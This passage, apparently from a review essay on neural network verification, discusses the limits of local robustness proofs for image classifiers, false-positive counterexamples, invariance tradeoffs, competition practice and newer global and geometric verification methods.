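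Katz and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles in both papers, as does the DLV team. These vehicles are a reason for both kinds of verification, since they need a camera system that recognises signs and a controller that keeps its distance.

**Public data and networks.** Public data cannot have started the shift to local robustness, because MNIST existed long before 2013 and nobody had used it to verify that property. Shared data probably did help the question spread, since teams could compare results on the same images. ACAS Xu suggests that public networks and properties could also make a safety problem a standard test, if somebody had already written the specification. Katz and colleagues published both, and in the 2020 competition theirs were the exception in a set of image classifiers. The competition still uses 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026.

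These records establish the order of events and that a definition was borrowed, but they cannot show what researchers would have verified if nobody had found adversarial examples. The competitions don't represent the whole field, because they began years after the change and their lists reflect what participants chose to submit. Robustness drew many new people and tools, but nothing here shows that it took people or tools away from work on controllers.

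The closest comparison is Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 "local safety" property, which resembled local robustness but did not prompt a similar amount of research. That suggests that having such a property to prove was not enough, and that people also needed to see accurate networks violate it. But solvers at the time could handle only tiny networks, which might be enough to explain why the property remained obscure.

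## What a proof about one image's neighbourhood leaves open

A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but they all lie close to one chosen image. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out two limits of such proofs. First, nobody can list all the images around which the label should stay constant, because nobody can foresee every image a classifier will receive. Second, small norm balls are "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". People agree that everything in a small enough ball should get the same label, but the region they would label alike is presumably larger and less regular.

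### The next photograph

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 randomly chosen test images and proves local robustness around 900 of them. Those proofs do not guarantee that the network is robust around a new image. If the new image comes from the same source as the test images, the chance that the network is robust around it is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. This is a statistical estimate, like ordinary test accuracy, and it no longer applies if the classifier receives a different kind of image.

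An image that looks nearly identical to the original can lie outside the ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one under the usual norms. In an MNIST digit, the shift turns some black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, so the L-infinity distance can be close to 1. A proof at radius 0.1 around the original does not cover the shifted copy.

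One way round the problem is to check each input as it arrives. Globally robust networks include a function that tries to certify that no small change could alter the label just given. But errors in the code can make the certificate wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit such errors in earlier implementations. Some of these implementations used power iteration, which approaches a matrix's operator norm from below. If it stops too early, the estimated norm is too low and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with support for proofs, and proved the code correct. Someone still has to decide what the system should do when an input fails the check.

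### Every classifier has a boundary

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva argue that the effort to prove classifiers robust is misguided. They prove that no classifier that uses more than one label can be locally robust around every real-valued input, however small the radius. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and the inputs on either side of that point can be as close together as you like.

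They illustrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers. It labels 0, 0.3 and 0.4 as class 0, and 0.7 and 1 as class 1, with the boundary at about 0.6946. Someone who checked only the training points would find the classifier robust at every radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. At the boundary, it is not robust at any radius.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that VNN-COMP's practice of testing robustness at sampled images is flawed, and that any classifier declared locally robust is "guaranteed not to be so". The theorem is correct, but this conclusion confuses robustness around particular inputs with robustness everywhere. A proof that the label stays constant within 0.005 of 0.7 is true, but it does not cover 0.6946, which is outside that range. It would be a mistake to infer from proofs around selected images that "the network is robust".

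Izza and Marques-Silva also tested 13 binarized networks, which use very coarse weights and activations so that logic solvers can handle them. For every network, the solver took at most 158 seconds to find two inputs that differed in a single value but had different labels. The search allowed any input, so these pairs need not look like digits or photographs. Restricting the search to realistic inputs would make the result more relevant, but they doubt that anyone can reliably infer the distribution of real inputs from the tiny part of the input space that training data covers.

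They do see another use for the same tools, in explaining decisions. A verifier can fix some pixels and check whether changes to the others can alter the label. Freeing pixels one at a time, as long as the label still cannot change, leaves a minimal set of fixed pixels that guarantees the decision.

### Counterexamples that people would accept

Some handwritten 0s look a little like a 6. If a network labels a slightly altered copy of one as a 6, it violates local robustness, but a person might accept either label. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The paper calls such a counterexample a false positive, although the verifier's result is correct.

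The researchers took three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks from VNN-COMP and chose 1,000 random images from each dataset. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition, at a radius of 0.03 for both datasets and also at 0.05 for MNIST. This produced too many counterexamples for people to judge, so a panel of other classifiers judged them. A label was acceptable if at least three of the nine MNIST classifiers, or four of the thirteen CIFAR-10 classifiers, gave it.

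The panel accepted the network's label for 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7 per cent) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 ones (3.4 per cent). The paper's headline figures, 6.9 and 1.95 per cent, are each for only one network at one radius.

Afzal and colleagues then checked the panel's judgements by eye for those two networks. For the MNIST network, 13 of the 48 counterexamples the panel had judged to be false positives were genuine mistakes, while 44 of the 647 it had judged to be mistakes were false positives. That makes 79 false positives out of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4 per cent. The paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not fit its counts. The corrected share for the CIFAR-10 network was 5.7 per cent.

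They also tried a more lenient property, which lets the network give any label that the panel gives to the original image. On the same MNIST network, the false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2 per cent. But the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of nearly 1,000. For many of the other images with a false positive, the verifier seems to have found a different counterexample that was a real mistake. The strict property had often produced an unconvincing example of a real failure, and less often rejected behaviour that people would have accepted.

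### A correct proof of the wrong property

The opposite error, keeping the same label when it should change, is harder to notice. If a ball is large enough to contain images that people would label differently, a network that gives them all the same label must get some wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such images from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each digit, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed L-infinity distance. One of the team also altered images by hand.

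Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change to each pixel | Altered by the algorithm | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another team had proved that, for at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images, its network gave the correct label throughout a ball of radius 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their 100 algorithmically altered images at that radius. It gave the original label for 96 per cent, but agreed with the labels people gave them for only 63 per cent. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people for 12 per cent, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but keeping the original label was the wrong requirement for many of these images.

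A radius of 0.4 is extreme for MNIST, since it allows black background pixels to rise to 0.4 and white ink pixels to fall to 0.6. At 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no network could be locally robust around both a 3 and a 5. Afzal and colleagues' radii of 0.03 and 0.05 are much safer, at least when the original digit is clear.

It is hard to say exactly when a radius becomes too large, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack left digits readable at 0.25, but at 0.3 deliberate alterations changed what people saw in about a quarter of the images.

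Photographs have the same problem. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A ball of that radius around the original image includes the pineapple, but a smaller one excludes some of the imperceptible noise.

A better distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, you could label any image correctly by finding the nearest example. A norm ball therefore still requires a definition of "cat" unless its radius is so small that nobody would dispute the label of any image inside it.

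### Would an attacker keep the changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people could not detect, but found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to evade automated copyright checks, because their viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

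An attacker may not need to alter an input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the network to make a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy, as retraining did for Bastani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only the background, by more than 0.3, the digits stayed readable but the network failed on every image. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and usually needed about six tries to cause a mistake.

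They criticize work that presents small changes as a security problem, but accept that there may be other reasons to study such changes. Goodfellow, a member of the team, disagreed with part of the argument. He wrote that the ordinary test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use a classifier, and that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how many errors exist. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, very reliably finds an error in most undefended networks.

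The practical case for local robustness is weaker than it first appears. An attacker often has easier options than making small changes to an image. When there is no attacker, random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013.

### Why prove it anyway?

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends robustness within norm balls as a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical. Even if attackers have easier methods, a network that gives a different answer after an invisible change has made a mistake. This argument is good for small balls around clear images, but it fails for the large MNIST balls that Tramèr and colleagues studied, because a network that labelled every digit as people do would not be locally robust there. The paper also argues that certification can end the cycle of new defences and new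 attacks, though only for the changes the certificate covers.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) repeats the practical argument that local robustness is well defined even where nobody can write a full specification. But being easy to define does not make local robustness sufficient for safe use.

A precise property also lets researchers compare tools. Ladner and colleagues describe how the VNN-COMP organisers run every verifier themselves on the same networks and specifications, using cloud computers of equal cost. Small ambiguities can still affect the scores. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by less than a fixed tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "violation" just outside the ball. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified region.

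### Turning the camera

Verifiers can also check sets of images other than norm balls. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to study camera movement. In one example, a camera pointing at a traffic sign turns by up to 10 degrees, and a single pixel goes from black to white and then to grey. The resulting images depend on only one number, the angle, but an L-infinity ball containing all of them would have to be very large and would include many unrelated images.

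The method works as follows:

1. Use the geometry of the scene to calculate each pixel's value at any given angle.
2. Sample these values at several angles and fit straight lines that roughly bound them from above and below.
3. Calculate how far the true values could cross these lines between the samples, and move the lines by that amount so that they hold at every angle.
4. Give the resulting bounds to a verifier, which tries to prove that the label stays the same.

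The third step uses a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a pixel's value crosses its line by 0.01 at one angle and by 0.02 at another angle 0.2 degrees away. If this error cannot change by more than 0.2 per degree, it can reach at most 0.035 between the two angles. Moving the line by 0.035 makes it a valid bound on that interval.

Durand and colleagues report bounds 7 per cent tighter than an earlier method's and running times up to 89 per cent shorter. They applied their method to VNN-COMP networks and found systematic weaknesses to changes in perspective. A classifier that judges runway visibility was also vulnerable to camera movement, which is a more useful finding for aviation than its sensitivity to arbitrary pixel changes.

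The guarantee depends on a model of the camera and the scene. It assumes that the lens distortion is known, that nothing blocks the view, and usually that the object is flat, like a sign or a road marking, though flatness does not matter if the camera only turns on the spot. The method calculates new images from an existing one, so they may differ from what a real camera would record. Each proof also starts from a single photograph, so the problem of extending the guarantee to other photographs remains unsolved.

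### Every input at once

Global robustness is meant to solve that problem, but it has to allow for the boundaries between labels. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes the requirement near them. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* instead looks for the minimum lead the winning label needs so that a given kind of change cannot alter it, whatever the input.

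In the toy network from the first section, any input whose label leads by more than 0.4 is safe from a change of up to 0.1, including inputs that nobody has tested. The scores tie at x = 2, while A leads by 0.4 at x = 1.9 and B leads by 0.4 at x = 2.1. Near the boundary at −3, the scores change more slowly, so a lead of 0.1 is enough.

For real networks, the verifier VHAGaR calculates lower and upper bounds on this threshold. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between its bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier global verifier. However, someone still has to choose the kind of change to consider. The threshold also has to hold for meaningless inputs. If the network is very confident about some patch of static but a small change alters its label, the threshold may be so high that it excludes many genuine photographs.

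In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) consider only meaningful inputs, which they describe with probabilistic programs (programs that make random choices). Their guarantee is statistical, so rare failures may remain, and its relevance depends on how well the program describes the inputs. Someone has to supply that description, as an engineer has to supply the input ranges for a controller.

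Researchers are also adapting the search methods of local verifiers to global properties. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does this for properties that compare several runs of a network. These properties can express fairness as well as robustness, for example by requiring that two loan applicants who differ only in age or gender receive the same decision. That requirement needs no norm ball, because each input variable has a meaning and people can specify which ones should affect the decision.
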